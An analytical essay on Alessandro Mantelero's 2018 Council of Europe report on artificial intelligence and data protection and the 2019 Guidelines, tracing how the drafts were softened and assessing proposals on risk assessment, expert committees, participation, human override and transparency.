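# Mantelero's Report for the Council of Europe on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection (2018–2019)

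## Origin and status of the report and the Guidelines

In 2018 Alessandro Mantelero, an associate professor of private law at the Polytechnic University of Turin, wrote a report for the Council of Europe on artificial intelligence (AI) and personal data protection. Mantelero's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2018) mainly proposes that those who build or use AI on such data should assess in advance how it may affect people's rights and society, and that the people affected should take part in the assessment. In January 2019 a Council of Europe committee adopted a short set of Guidelines that builds on the report. The Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019), a printed edition from November of that year, contains both texts, although they have different authors and different authority.

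### The Council of Europe and Convention 108

The Council of Europe is a Strasbourg-based organisation of 46 states. It is separate from the European Union and larger, and it is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court that hears complaints under it. It works mainly through treaties that states can choose to join. One of them, Convention 108 of 1981, sets rules for the automatic processing of personal data and is open to states outside Europe. Cabo Verde and Mexico joined on 1 October 2018, bringing the number of parties to 53, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2018) of a plenary meeting that November.

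A protocol modernising Convention 108 opened for signature on 10 October 2018, while Mantelero was still revising the report. The Council of Europe calls the modernised treaty Convention 108+. The protocol needs 38 ratifications to enter into force, and the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026) reports that Moldova became the 34th state to ratify it on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) for October and *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) for early November show no further ratification, so Convention 108+ appears still not to be in force in December 2026. The Guidelines ask developers to follow the principles of Convention 108+ and cite two of its articles, although it had not taken effect when the Committee adopted the Guidelines.

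The parties to Convention 108 have seats on its Consultative Committee, and a smaller Bureau prepares the Committee's work. According to the Council of Europe minutes, participants in the November 2018 plenary included staff of national data protection authorities, officials of justice, interior and foreign ministries, and a legal adviser from Azerbaijan's State Security Service. Governments that use AI and the authorities that supervise its use therefore both had a say in the wording of the Guidelines.

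### Mantelero and the Big Data Guidelines

Mantelero was an obvious choice, having already written the Committee's guidelines on "big data", the analysis of very large datasets. The Spanish edition, the Council of Europe's *Directrices sobre la protección de las personas* (2017), credits Mantelero with the first draft and the later versions. The Committee adopted these Big Data Guidelines on 23 January 2017 after consulting its 50 voting members in writing. Denmark, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg abstained, and Germany and Ireland objected. A notice published at the time, *Guidelines on Protecting Individuals' Personal Data in a World of Big Data*, also reports this result, but neither the notice nor the footnote that records the result gives the countries' reasons.

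The AI report largely extends that earlier work. Mantelero takes from it testing, the use of less data, expert committees, a precautionary approach, a risk assessment that covers ethical and social concerns, and the freedom of human decision-makers to depart from a machine's recommendation. All of these, he writes, "can be equally applied to AI". He adds the role of transparency and the choice of values that should underpin AI, and raises the possibility of limits on its use.

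### The report's premise and scope

Mantelero starts from the premise that every use of AI involves data processing, which is what Convention 108 regulates. A court and an employer may use AI for quite different ends, but data processing is the "common core" of both uses. Mantelero attributes AI's breakthrough in the preceding decade to cloud computing, which made bandwidth, storage and computing power widely available, and to the growing share of daily life recorded as data. Personal data became "both the source and the target" of AI applications, such as personal assistants and smart home devices.

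Mantelero concedes that data protection law does not cover all the effects of AI on human rights and society. The law helps partly by revealing which data an organisation uses and for what purpose, facts that anyone who wants to know which other rights are at risk needs first. This argument is persuasive for systems that profile or judge people, but less so for systems that can do harm without using personal data, as software that balances a power grid might.

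Even within data protection, the old principles fit AI imperfectly, and a footnote in the Council of Europe printing gives two examples. An organisation should know why it is collecting data when it collects them, but large-scale analysis makes it hard to identify a specific purpose at that point. In machine learning, where a program derives its rules from examples, the developer specifies the purpose but may be unable to predict or explain how the system will achieve it.

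The report then sets out three precepts for regulating AI: an approach based on values, including social and ethical ones; risk assessment and management; and participation. Mantelero wants them expressed as broad principles. He argues that detailed legislation reacts too slowly to technical change, and that principles leave room for local differences, which matter in an organisation with as many legal cultures as the Council of Europe.

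He also names five key elements of AI development under Convention 108. Proportionality means that efficiency should not prevail over people's rights and freedoms, and that legislators should aim to curb AI applications to protect individual and social interests. Responsibility, which is "not merely accountability", means that developers and decision-makers should act in a socially responsible way, with special bodies to support and monitor them. Under risk management, developers and decision-makers should look for possible adverse consequences and take measures to prevent or reduce them. Participation gives citizens a voice in that assessment, though decision-makers remain just as accountable for the outcome. The fifth element is transparency. Mantelero accepts that AI systems allow only limited transparency, but he values even that because it helps citizens take part and makes the assessment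 more accurate.

Mantelero admits that all this may raise costs and delay products. He also admitted this in the first draft, *Artificial Intelligence and data protection* (June 2018), but claimed no financial benefit there. Later versions add that the approach will save money in the medium to long term through more accurate systems, greater trust and fewer complaints. The evidence for this is slight. Mantelero cites a World Economic Forum publication for the point about trust, but nothing for the claim that businesses are already "mature enough" to treat responsibility as their primary goal.

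The report sets aside most questions specific to one sector, such as labour, the courts, crime control or contracts, as well as AI's environmental and political effects. Its last pages do discuss public procurement and the workplace, including wearable devices that an employer provides for health reasons and an employee also uses for sport. The report entirely excludes human-like AI, along with the related questions of machine liability and "risks for humanity". Mantelero supports this choice partly by pointing out that Convention 108 refers to "automatic" and never to "autonomous" processing, which he reads as implying that autonomy belongs to human beings. This argument is weak because it relies on one adjective in a 1981 treaty.

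His other reason was that "we are still very far from so-called General AI". That judgement now looks mistaken. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model could write software, prove theorems that mathematicians had long been unable to prove, and work through long tasks without supervision. Researchers disagreed mainly about how many years remained before AI matched human experts in every field. According to Moldova's National Centre for the Personal Data Protection, the Committee's Bureau has since taken up large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, as a data protection topic.

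### From draft report to adopted Guidelines

Mantelero dated the first draft 11 June 2018 and subtitled it "Challenges and envisaged remedies". It was an outline for the Committee's plenary later that month, and according to a note on the cover, the topics would be developed in light of the plenary's comments. A fuller draft, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (Mantelero, 2018), followed on 17 September, and another on 15 October.

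The September and October drafts carry the same document number, T-PD(2018)09Rev, as does the report listed on the agendas of the Committee's November plenary and the Bureau's December meeting. The number alone therefore does not identify a version, and the wording differs between versions. In September Mantelero wrote that "we need to slow the drive" towards turning all of life into data; by October, "slow" had become "critically assess". "Europe's leading position" in data protection became a "European active role". One earlier revision made the report stricter. In June Mantelero had written that legislators "can limit" AI applications; from September, the wording is that they "should aim to curb" them.

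The Bureau met in Paris on 24–26 September, heard Mantelero and decided to send "proposed guiding policies" to its participants for comment, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2018) of the meeting. The largest difference between the two drafts is that the October one ends with a new third part of 23 paragraphs, headed "Guidelines". Two days after that draft, the Committee's secretariat issued practically the same paragraphs separately as the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) of 17 October, with a footnote stating that they "derive from and are built upon" the report.

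Delegations then sent written comments. The plenary of 20–22 November discussed the draft with Mantelero and decided that it should be revised and opened to further comments. The revised version, the Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) of 30 November, has 26 paragraphs and a new introduction. The Bureau reviewed the draft with Mantelero on 17–19 December and, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Abridged Report* (2018), asked for another revision and another round of comments before the Committee voted in writing. The Committee adopted the Guidelines on 25 January 2019, a hundred days after the first separate draft. The Council printed them together with the report in November 2019, leaving out the report's third part, which the adopted text had replaced.

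### Authority and wording

The report represents only Mantelero's views. The Council of Europe printing carries a notice under his name that the opinions "do not necessarily reflect the official policy of the Council of Europe". The Council was less careful in its announcement of 30 January 2019, *New Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, which introduces quotations from the report with the phrase "As the Convention's Committee stated". One quotation claims that AI is "largely unregulated and often not grounded on fundamental rights". The Committee never adopted that sentence, and the Guidelines contain no statement as blunt.

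The Guidelines are the Committee's own text, but they are not binding. They set out "baseline measures" that governments and companies "should follow", and they do not change the European Convention on Human Rights or Convention 108. A company would not break the law merely by ignoring them. Its legal duties come from national law, including the law by which its government implements the treaty. A regulator could still cite the Guidelines as a statement of good practice, which is one reason the delegations' choice of verbs matters.

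The adopted text has three parts. The first six paragraphs give general guidance in the form of principles. The next twelve address developers, manufacturers and service providers (the October draft had addressed only developers), and cover subjects from the choice of training data to telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. The last nine are for legislators and policy makers, and cover subjects including public purchasing, digital education and the resources of supervisory authorities, the independent bodies that enforce data protection law.

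The language of the Guidelines became softer between October 2018 and January 2019. This is clear from comparing the Council of Europe's drafts of 17 October and 30 November with its printed edition of the adopted text.

| Subject | 17 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 | 25 January 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarding human rights | "absolute pre-requisite" | "absolute pre-requisite" | "essential" |
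| Following the principles of Convention 108+ | "must" | "should" | "should" |
| Assessing adverse consequences | "have to" | "have to" | "should" |
| Designing against bias | "have to" | "shall" | "should" |
| Respecting the rights of data subjects (the people whom the data concern) | "cannot diminish" | "must" | "must at all times" |
| Putting duties on suppliers in public purchasing | "could" | "should" | "should" |

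Much of the softening came after the November plenary, and the strong phrase about human rights was removed only in the last revisions. The announcement of 30 January uses "essential pre-requisite", which mixes the old and new wording. Because the document is not binding, replacing "have to" with "should" removed no legal duty and made the wording fit the document's status. The last two rows of the table are exceptions to the softening. The provision on respect for data subjects' rights still uses "must", perhaps because those rights rest on the treaty itself, and the paragraph on public purchasing changed from an option to a recommendation.

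The October draft of the Guidelines lists four of Mantelero's five key elements: proportionality, responsibility, transparency and risk management. It omits participation, which never returned to the list, although a separate paragraph on risk assessment deals with it. By January the list also included lawfulness, fairness, purpose specification, data security and privacy by design, all familiar principles of data protection law. It combined responsibility, which Mantelero had carefully distinguished from accountability, with "demonstration of compliance (accountability)" in a single item.

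## Assessing risks to human rights and social values

Mantelero begins his case for risk assessment with the weakness of two older protections, consent and disclosure. Consent means little when people cannot understand what a system will do with their data, and few people could make sense of what a company discloses. If individuals cannot protect themselves, those who build or use the system have to look for possible harm beforehand.

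Mantelero also argues that bias is hard to correct after it has caused harm. In the Council of Europe printing he quotes the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who points out that it may be easy to notice that something is wrong with a dataset but much harder to find out what. Even someone who finds every source of bias may not know how much each one contributed. Mantelero concludes that assessment and careful design in advance "can be more effective" than analysis after a discriminatory result. In the Council of Europe draft of June 2018 he had written, without qualification, that they "are more efficient".

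The qualification was wise, because complexity makes problems harder to predict as well as to diagnose. A developer who cannot explain a biased result afterwards may have had little chance of foreseeing it. Mantelero's suggestions partly address this problem. Developers can run simulations on a limited amount of data before using a system widely, keep track of where their training data came from, and monitor the system once it is in use.

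Mantelero also argues for widening what an impact assessment covers. Data protection law already requires an assessment for some risky uses of personal data. In his account, the traditional assessment deals mainly with matters such as data security and data quality, which mean much the same everywhere. His version also covers other rights, in particular the right not to suffer discrimination, and "social and ethical values", which differ from one community to another. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already refers to risks to people's rights and freedoms in general, so the contrast is partly with how assessments are done in practice rather than with the law. Social and ethical values are the more radical addition and the harder one to apply.

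### Three layers of values

Mantelero uses the Big Data Guidelines to decide which values count, and finds in them an "architecture of values" with three layers. The most general layer consists of the values in international human rights charters, such as the European Convention on Human Rights. The second consists of the values and interests of the community in which an organisation will use the data. The third and most specific applies when an assessment reveals a high impact on ethical values. The controller (the person or body that decides why and how to process the data) can then ask an ethics committee to identify the values at stake in that particular use.

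A recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned shows why the layers might be useful. Mantelero mentions it in a footnote that quotes a *Guardian* article of 10 October 2018. The tool learned to judge applicants from patterns in résumés that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

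Mantelero does not take the case further, so the following is only an illustration of how an assessor might have applied his method. A narrow data protection assessment would have checked whether Amazon had obtained the résumés lawfully, stored them securely and kept them no longer than necessary. The tool could have met all three requirements and still marked women down.

At the level of human rights charters, the assessor would start from the European Convention's ban on sex discrimination in the enjoyment of the rights it protects. The Convention binds states rather than companies, but here it serves as a source of values. The assessor could change only the details that reveal the applicant's sex in a set of résumés and compare the scores, and a consistent gap would be a reason to stop.

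Community values would raise questions that no such test can settle. People in one country may expect an employer to make up for the past exclusion of women from technical work, while people in another may think this unfair to male applicants. The assessor would also have to decide whose views matter: those of the applicants, the existing staff or the wider public.

An ethics committee could then turn these general values into instructions for this tool that an engineer could act on. It might decide that past hiring patterns are not an acceptable measure of ability, that a career break should not lower a score, and that a recruiter must read every application the tool ranks near the bottom.

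The layers can also conflict, for example if a community regards male dominance of technical jobs as normal. Mantelero gives no explicit rule for this, but the charters should presumably prevail, since the Guidelines rule out any reading that would limit the European Convention.

A developer could fairly complain that none of this provides a fixed standard to build to. Mantelero partly concedes this, accepting that differences between communities make it "harder to identify a benchmark" and that charters may offer only "high-level guidance". He relies on committees to address the problem, and compares the arrangement to clinical trials, where general guidelines apply to everyone and a committee considers the circumstances of each study. The comparison is limited because a medical researcher usually cannot begin a trial without a committee's approval, whereas Mantelero's committees give advice.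 Two committees could also reach different conclusions about the same hiring tool, leaving a company that sells it in many countries unsure what to change.

This uncertainty would be a serious defect in a law that imposed fines, but it matters less in non-binding guidance. Mantelero also suggests that supervisory authorities could reduce it by publishing detailed guidelines on how to carry out an assessment, and that codes of conduct, standards and certification could help. The charter layer is also less uncertain than the objection implies, since a developer does not need a local committee to know that a hiring tool should not penalise women.

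### Committees of experts

Mantelero gives these committees a broader job than choosing values. He argues that AI designers should not control development alone, because their technical background may leave them less aware of the social consequences of their decisions. Specialists in law, ethics and social science could compensate for this. They might also notice bias that comes from the composition of the development team, for instance when it includes few women or members of minorities.

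Mantelero considers committees at two levels, national and company. A national committee, such as the one proposed in France by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani, would issue general guidance, much as national bioethics committees do. Its work could overlap with that of data protection, competition and national security authorities. A company committee would advise on particular applications, which creates fewer such conflicts. He notes that several companies already had such bodies, such as Axon's AI ethics board.

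The committee's membership should depend on the application. Where the application raises significant social issues, the committee needs legal, ethical or sociological expertise as well as people who know the field in question. In simpler cases, one expert in ethics and society could be enough, with a role like that of a company's data protection officer. Mantelero adds in a footnote that the appointment and quality of members should be subject to a mandatory requirement, but the Guidelines don't contain one.

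A weakness of a company committee is that the company may choose its members, pay them and ignore their advice. Mantelero recognises the danger of conflicts of interest and asks whether members should come from inside or outside the company, but does not answer. He suggests that national legislators "might empower" supervisory authorities to scrutinise a committee when shortcomings in its abilities or decisions affect data processing. This would let an outsider intervene, but the authority would first have to learn that something was wrong, and its staff may know more about data protection than about ethics.

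Mantelero expects committees to be most useful in predictive justice, crime detection and predictive policing, where secrecy and competing interests make it hard to inform or involve the public. Independence matters most in these areas because a committee would partly stand in for the people the system affects, and they would have little means of checking the committee's work.

### Participation by the people affected

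Experts cannot always replace the people a system affects. Mantelero writes that in some cases analysis is "impossible without engaging the target communities or groups". These people may know of problems that the system's controller has underestimated or ignored. Rejected applicants, for example, might have told Amazon about features of their careers that an automated ranking would misread. Involving affected people also reduces the risk that an assessment overlooks a group, and can clarify which interests and values are in competition.

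Mantelero borrows the idea of participation from social impact assessment and from guidance on human rights impact assessment, where the Danish Institute for Human Rights treats engagement as the "core cross-cutting component". He suggests that participation can achieve more than transparency alone and may lead developers to design a system together with the people it will affect.

Controllers keep their responsibilities "as leaders of the entire process". Without this rule, a company could hold a few meetings, release a harmful product and point to the participants' agreement. The rule is sound, but Mantelero does not explain how to choose participants, what a controller should do when they disagree, or how to consult people whom no one can yet identify, such as next year's job applicants.

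### Machine bias and human error

Mantelero writes that bias can enter an AI system through data scientists' methods, the social history recorded in the data, the selection of sources and the analyst's expectations. He adds that machines can make mistakes quite unlike human ones, and can sort people into groups that match none of the categories in discrimination law. In the Council of Europe draft of 17 September 2018, he called bias "the most critical issue for data-intensive applications". In versions from October onward, he instead began the passage by accepting that accurate AI can reduce or eliminate human bias.

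Despite that concession, Mantelero rejects the argument that machines should not be held to a higher standard because people are biased too. He says human fallibility cannot excuse machine bias, and gives four reasons why the comparison "does not work". The June draft had only three of them and made the milder claim that people often frame the comparison wrongly.

Mantelero first argues that a flawed system treats everyone in similar circumstances in the same flawed way, like a product with a design defect, whereas a human error "only affects an individual case". He is right about machines but too generous to people. A prejudiced recruiter can reject good candidates for an entire career, and many recruiters may share the same prejudice. The pattern in Amazon's résumés resulted from a male-dominated industry. Repetition also has an advantage, because a developer who finds a flaw in one system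 can correct it for everyone. Repetition is therefore a strong reason to test systems before release, but a weaker reason to refuse to compare them with people.

Mantelero's claim about error rates is weaker now than when he made it. He accepted that AI had approached or surpassed human performance in fields such as labelling images, but wrote that "most complicated decision-making tasks have higher error rates". He relied on a 2018 Chatham House report and, from October, a 2016 study by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues on predicting the decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The 2016 study is an odd choice, because studies of this kind count a prediction as wrong when it differs from the court's decision, so they cannot show that a program makes more errors than judges do.

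Mantelero's claim about error rates no longer holds as a general statement, given what AI can now do in mathematics and software. But hiring lacks the clear standard of correctness that a mathematical proof has, because people disagree about who deserves a job. If developers both train and score a hiring tool on past decisions, a high score may only mean that the tool accurately reproduces the old bias. Better AI therefore doesn't remove Mantelero's worry about discrimination.

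Mantelero also says that society accepts and excuses human error more readily than machine error, which affects how willing people are to adopt fallible AI. He cites no evidence for this, and even if it is true, it does not show that the attitude is justified. A woman who loses a job because of a recruiter's prejudice is no better off than one who loses it because of a biased program. A better argument may be that people, unlike machines, can answer for their decisions, but Mantelero does not develop it.

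His most persuasive reason, added in September, is that totals don't show who is harmed. Suppose that 500 women and 500 men, all well qualified, apply for jobs. Human recruiters wrongly reject 50 of each, while a program wrongly rejects 70 women and 10 men. With the program, total errors fall from 100 to 80, but a woman's risk of wrongful rejection rises from 10% to 14% while a man's falls from 10% to 2%. Mantelero wants the assessment to consider which groups suffer, in what conditions and how severely.

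Mantelero is criticizing a German principle that licensing self-driving cars is not justifiable unless they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. His criticism is a little unfair, because the principle sets a minimum and does not imply that a lower total of harm is enough. According to another footnote in the same Council of Europe printing, the German ethics commission also ruled out distinctions by age or gender in unavoidable accidents. The example of the job applicants also depends on comparing the program with people. Mantelero has shown that comparisons between machines and people need to include how harm is distributed, which is a more modest conclusion than that such comparisons do not work.

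Mantelero ends with the precautionary approach, which means acting against a possible serious harm before it is certain. He thinks it requires policies that prevent risks "rather than a mere reduction of harm". Taken strictly, this would count against a self-driving car that killed far fewer people than human drivers but still killed some. It also fits poorly with his definition of risk management, which allows for reducing harm.

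### What reached the Guidelines

Neither the four reasons nor the three layers appear in the Guidelines. There is only a reference to the Big Data Guidelines in paragraph I.4, which recommends a wider view of the possible outcomes of data processing. Paragraph I.3 calls the avoidance and mitigation of risk "a necessary element of responsible innovation". The table traces the more specific proposals through the Council of Europe drafts of 17 October and 30 November and the adopted text.

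| Subject | 17 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 | 25 January 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the wider view, beyond rights (I.4) | "collective social and ethical values" | "collective social and ethical values" | "the functioning of democracies and social and ethical values" |
| Precautionary approach (II.2) | "risk prevention policies" | "risk prevention policies" | "risk prevention and mitigation measures" |
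| Committees of experts (II.6) | "should be involved" | developers "may be supported by" them | developers "are encouraged to set up and consult" them |
| Participatory assessment (II.7) | "should be adopted" | "should be considered" | "should be encouraged" |
| Control of committees (III.7) | supervisory authorities "should be empowered to scrutinise" them | "appropriate mechanisms" for independence | "appropriate mechanisms" for independence |

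Some of the January changes broadened the text. In both drafts, paragraph II.2 concerned the rights "of data subjects". The adopted version omits those words, so it can also cover people harmed by the use of a system that never processed their data. Paragraph II.3 had dealt with "data biases" and now covers "any potential biases", which fits Mantelero's view that bias can also come from developers' decisions. But the assessment that developers are asked to make under II.2 covers only effects on human rights and fundamental freedoms. Social and ethical values, the most distinctive part of Mantelero's assessment, appear in the general principle in I.4 but not in II.2.

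The wording on participation was weakened the most. "Should be encouraged" is more favourable than "should be considered", but it gives developers no task and does not specify who should do the encouraging. None of the three texts includes Mantelero's warning that participation does not relieve controllers of responsibility.

The November wording on committees replaced a specific power to intervene with unspecified "appropriate mechanisms". These could include scrutiny by a supervisory authority, but could also mean a company's own rules on conflicts of interest. The October paragraph had gone further than Mantelero's report, changing his "might empower" to "should be empowered" and adding lack of independence to the grounds for intervention. The November wording at least applies from the outset, rather than only after a committee has failed.

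Several of these changes resemble requests from governments. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Draft Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), dated the day before the November plenary opened, includes a revised text from Germany. It says participatory assessment "should be considered", the phrase that appears in the next draft. Germany's text also leaves III.7 blank, presumably because Germany wanted to delete the power of scrutiny. Switzerland asked whether the "committees of experts" were really ethics committees, which it said ought to be independent. The November draft keeps the name but adds "independent". Switzerland also asked for "individuals and communities" instead of "groups" in the paragraph on participation, and the new draft has "individuals and groups".

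These similarities do not prove that the comments caused the changes, because delegations also discussed the draft in the plenary and the revised text does not show who proposed each change. Not every request succeeded. Portugal's submission kept "should be adopted" for participatory assessment and listed participation among the key elements of AI development. Estonia wanted controllers to consult a supervisory authority only about significant effects that they could not reduce with available technology and at a reasonable cost. The adopted paragraph III.5 instead recommends consultation whenever an AI application could significantly affect people's rights.

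The November draft referred only to preventing risks, and mitigation was added later. The addition weakens the strict precaution that Mantelero defended against the German rule on cars, but brings the Guidelines closer to his own definition of risk management. It also makes the paragraph more usable, since developers can rarely eliminate every risk and would otherwise have no guidance on those that remain.

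## Human choice, transparency and monitoring

### Consent and the choice to do without AI

Mantelero distrusts consent partly because the technology is hard to understand. In the Council of Europe printing he also blames long privacy notices, obscure interfaces and "lock-ins", which keep people on a service because their friends use it or because leaving is technically hard. AI makes this worse by profiling and nudging people without their knowledge, so they may agree to something a company has already steered them towards. Legal scholars have proposed more flexible forms of consent. Broad consent covers a whole field of future uses, and dynamic consent lets people change their decisions as a project develops. Mantelero thinks these may help in some contexts but do not solve the problem.

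Mantelero argues that people should be free to decide whether to use AI at all, before they are asked to consent to any particular use of their data. They should have a right to a "non-smart version" of devices and services, which he calls a "zero option". He quotes a 2016 warning from Canada's privacy commissioner about an "erosion of choice" for people who would prefer ordinary appliances. The zero option goes further than a privacy setting that limits what a smart television collects, because it requires that someone still sell televisions without the smart functions.

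The zero option can also be collective, with a community deciding what role AI should play in social life and in decisions about whole groups. Individuals cannot refuse some uses of AI on their own. A resident can decline to buy a smart speaker but cannot opt out of software that helps the police decide which streets to patrol. Mantelero does not explain who belongs to the community or how it should decide. A town could vote for a system that mostly burdens one neighbourhood, whose residents would gain little from the town's freedom to choose.

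The Council of Europe draft of 17 October 2018 gave individuals and communities a right "to freely decide" the role of AI. In the compilation of comments, Germany and Portugal kept the phrase, but Switzerland asked whether the Committee meant to assert a right or only wanted to bring people and civil society into the debate. By 30 November the right had been removed, and paragraph III.8 instead recommends that individuals, groups and other stakeholders be "informed and actively involved in the debate". Switzerland's question was fair, because a right needs someone who must respect it, and the October text did not specify who. However, the new wording leaves an authority free to hold a debate and then do what it had already planned.

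The individual side of the zero option survived in a weaker form. Under the October version, developers "should" provide alternatives to AI-equipped devices and services when technically feasible. Paragraph II.9 of the adopted text merely encourages suppliers to offer "feasible alternatives". Without the word "technically", a supplier can more easily argue that an alternative would cost too much.

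Two governments proposed further forms of individual control. One of them, Italy, wanted AI systems to give users "constant control" over their purposes and effects. The Council of Europe draft of 30 November adopted most of this, but paragraph I.6 of the final text instead recommends "meaningful control by data subjects". The change from users to data subjects is an improvement, because the user of policing software is the police force, while the data subjects are the people in its records. The paragraph also mentions a system's effects on society, and it remains unclear how one person could control those.

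Switzerland proposed extending the right to object in Article 9 of Convention 108+, which lets people object to the processing of their data unless the controller can show overriding legitimate grounds. It wanted people to be able to oppose technologies that influence their opinions and personal development. The November draft followed the proposal closely, but paragraph II.12 of the adopted text refers to "processing based on" such technologies. Someone could therefore object when a video platform uses their viewing history to select political videos for them, but not to recommendation systems as such. The provision relates closely to Mantelero's concern about hidden nudging, although people can object only to influence they have noticed.

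### Effective freedom to reject a result

Having a person make the final decision is a common safeguard in automated systems, but Mantelero argues that a person's presence "is not per se sufficient" and that the person also needs "effective freedom" to reject the system's result. Results that look mathematical seem objective, and the processing behind them may be too complex to question. The person deciding is also often a subordinate, who may fear punishment for ignoring the system.

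Suppose that predictive policing software marks four blocks on a map as likely places for burglary tonight, and a sergeant has to decide where to send two patrol cars. She knows that officers arrested the suspected burglar yesterday, but the software has not taken this into account. The decision is formally hers, but her freedom in practice depends on whether she can see what the prediction is based on and has time to check it. It also depends on whether she must write a justification only when she departs from the map, and on what her superiors will do if a burglary occurs in a block she left unpatrolled. If she follows the map and the patrols find nothing, probably nobody will ask why. A sensible officer might therefore follow the map even when she thinks it is wrong, which would make her approval a formality.

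An assessor could check how often officers depart from the map and what happens to them when they do. A low rate would not prove that they lack the freedom to do so, since the map may usually be right. The force could learn more by including implausible predictions in training exercises and counting how many officers reject them.

Mantelero offers little evidence that human decision-makers are under pressure to follow algorithms. He quotes the legal scholars Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who warn that deference to algorithms may weaken officials' ability to make decisions, but he cites no experiment on how often human reviewers catch a system's errors. Letting people overrule a system also carries a risk, because a police officer may reject a good prediction out of prejudice. The Big Data Guidelines partly addressed this by protecting decision-makers who depart from a system's recommendation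 "on the basis of reasonable arguments". The AI Guidelines omit that condition. Keeping it would have allowed a police force to ask officers who reject a prediction for their reasons, ideally while asking the same of officers who follow one.

Mantelero thinks that if people cannot oversee a system effectively, the authority should consider whether to use it at all. The groups the system may affect should discuss its risks and, if the authority adopts it, monitor its use.

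The sergeant's local knowledge matters because software may lack context. Mantelero distinguishes de-contextualised data, which omit facts about the situation where the result will be used, from de-contextualised models, which are built for one purpose or population and then used for another. His example of such a model is PredPol, a predictive policing product. Citing Joan Donovan and colleagues, he writes that its algorithm was first created to predict earthquakes, and that police later used it to find likely crime locations and decide where to send officers. Mantelero's *Report on Artificial Intelligence*, the outline of 11 June 2018, does not include the example and mentions only the loss of context in data.

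Paragraph II.5 of the Guidelines recommends that those who develop and use AI consider the risks of de-contextualised data and de-contextualised models. For example, reusing an earthquake model to predict crime is not necessarily a mistake, but crime records, unlike seismometer readings, depend partly on where police patrol. If software sends more officers to a block, they may record more offences there, which raises the next prediction. A sergeant who knows that extra patrols produced last month's high figures can allow for this if she is free to do so.

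Mantelero's main point about human review is in paragraph III.4, which recommends that legislators and policy makers preserve people's freedom not to rely on an AI recommendation. The drafts gave "fears of potential liability" as one reason people defer to AI, but the adopted text refers to "fears of challenging decisions suggested by AI applications". The new phrase covers more kinds of pressure, including deference to superiors. However, it no longer names liability, the cause that legislators could most easily remove, by protecting officials who depart from a recommendation in good faith.

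Under paragraph II.8, suppliers' products should respect people's right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing" without having their views considered. The paragraph closely follows Article 9 of Convention 108+. It is absent from the draft of 30 November, so the Committee added it in the last eight weeks before adoption. Switzerland had mentioned the right concerning automated decisions when proposing the right to object, but the drafts do not show who asked for the paragraph.

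The word "solely" brings back the distinction that Mantelero thought inadequate. A police force could argue that no decision is solely automated because a sergeant approves every patrol plan, even if she has never felt able to reject one. Counting her approval only when she is free to withhold it would be consistent with III.4, but the Guidelines do not connect that paragraph to II.8. Unlike III.4, II.8 offers the person affected a hearing. This would be more useful to a man whom the software identified by name than to the residents of a marked block, who might struggle to show that a patrol plan is a decision about them.

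### What transparency can reveal

In Mantelero's account, transparency may mean telling people that an organisation uses AI, describing the system's logic, or giving access to the algorithm and the data used to train it. An organisation can provide this information before or after it makes a decision.

A general notice does little to prevent unfair use. Residents who learn that the police use predictive software still do not know whether it treats their neighbourhood fairly. Access to the algorithm could reveal bias, but it may conflict with intellectual property or the duty to protect other people's data. In predictive policing, it could also prevent the police from doing their job, presumably because offenders could learn where patrols were likely to go. Even with access, the model may be too complex to understand, and few people have the time and skill to examine it. The shortage of skill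 matters less now that AI can read and test code cheaply. However, reading a neural network's code reveals little, because the system's behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned from data.

Mantelero therefore prefers describing the algorithm's logic, which can be done briefly or in detail. A police force might disclose only that its software takes past offences as input and produces a map of risky areas. It could also explain which variables the software uses and how much weight each one has. Such a detailed description is harder to give for deep learning, where even the developers may be unable to explain a result. Developers also update many algorithms continually, so a description may soon be out of date. Letting people try different inputs can help, but they may draw the wrong conclusion about which inputs matter.

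Mantelero also mentions in a footnote that explanations for individuals do not address effects on groups. Every resident could receive an accurate explanation of a patrol decision without anyone learning that most patrols go to streets where one minority lives.

Software that looks for bias could help, but Mantelero doubts that "an algorithmic supervisor for algorithms" would make data governance less complex. He dismisses the idea too quickly, because a program that compares results for different groups can find a disparity without making the system simpler or explaining how it works. He argues more persuasively that transparency is valuable even if the algorithm remains obscure, since an organisation can still explain why it chose such a complex tool.

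Paragraph II.11 of the Guidelines recommends telling people when they interact with an AI application. It also refers to their right to know the reasoning behind any AI processing applied to them, including its consequences. The Guidelines cannot create this right, but Article 9 of Convention 108+ contains a similar one. Paragraph II.11 does not provide for access to code or training data.

Switzerland had asked for the notice, giving the example of a person chatting with a bot. It cited the *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence*, which includes transparency among its guiding principles. The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners had adopted the declaration on 23 October 2018, six days after the first separate draft of the Guidelines.

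The adopted text leaves a gap because it requires notice only when people "interact" with an AI application, whereas both earlier drafts entitled them to know "the AI applications used". If a program ranks a job applicant's résumé, she has not interacted with it in the ordinary sense. She can still ask for the reasoning behind the ranking, but she may not know that the program ranked her.

### Using less personal data

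Data minimisation, the principle that organisations should use no more personal data than they need, is hard to reconcile with machine learning, which usually requires large datasets. Mantelero accepts that only "a certain degree of minimisation is possible". Following Norway's data protection authority, he suggests that developers start with a limited amount of training data and monitor accuracy as they add more. He also mentions algorithms that gradually delete old data, but notes that this may make past decisions harder to explain. Sometimes an organisation can reduce its data use further by not using AI, for instance by surveying a sample of the population instead of collecting data on a large part of it.

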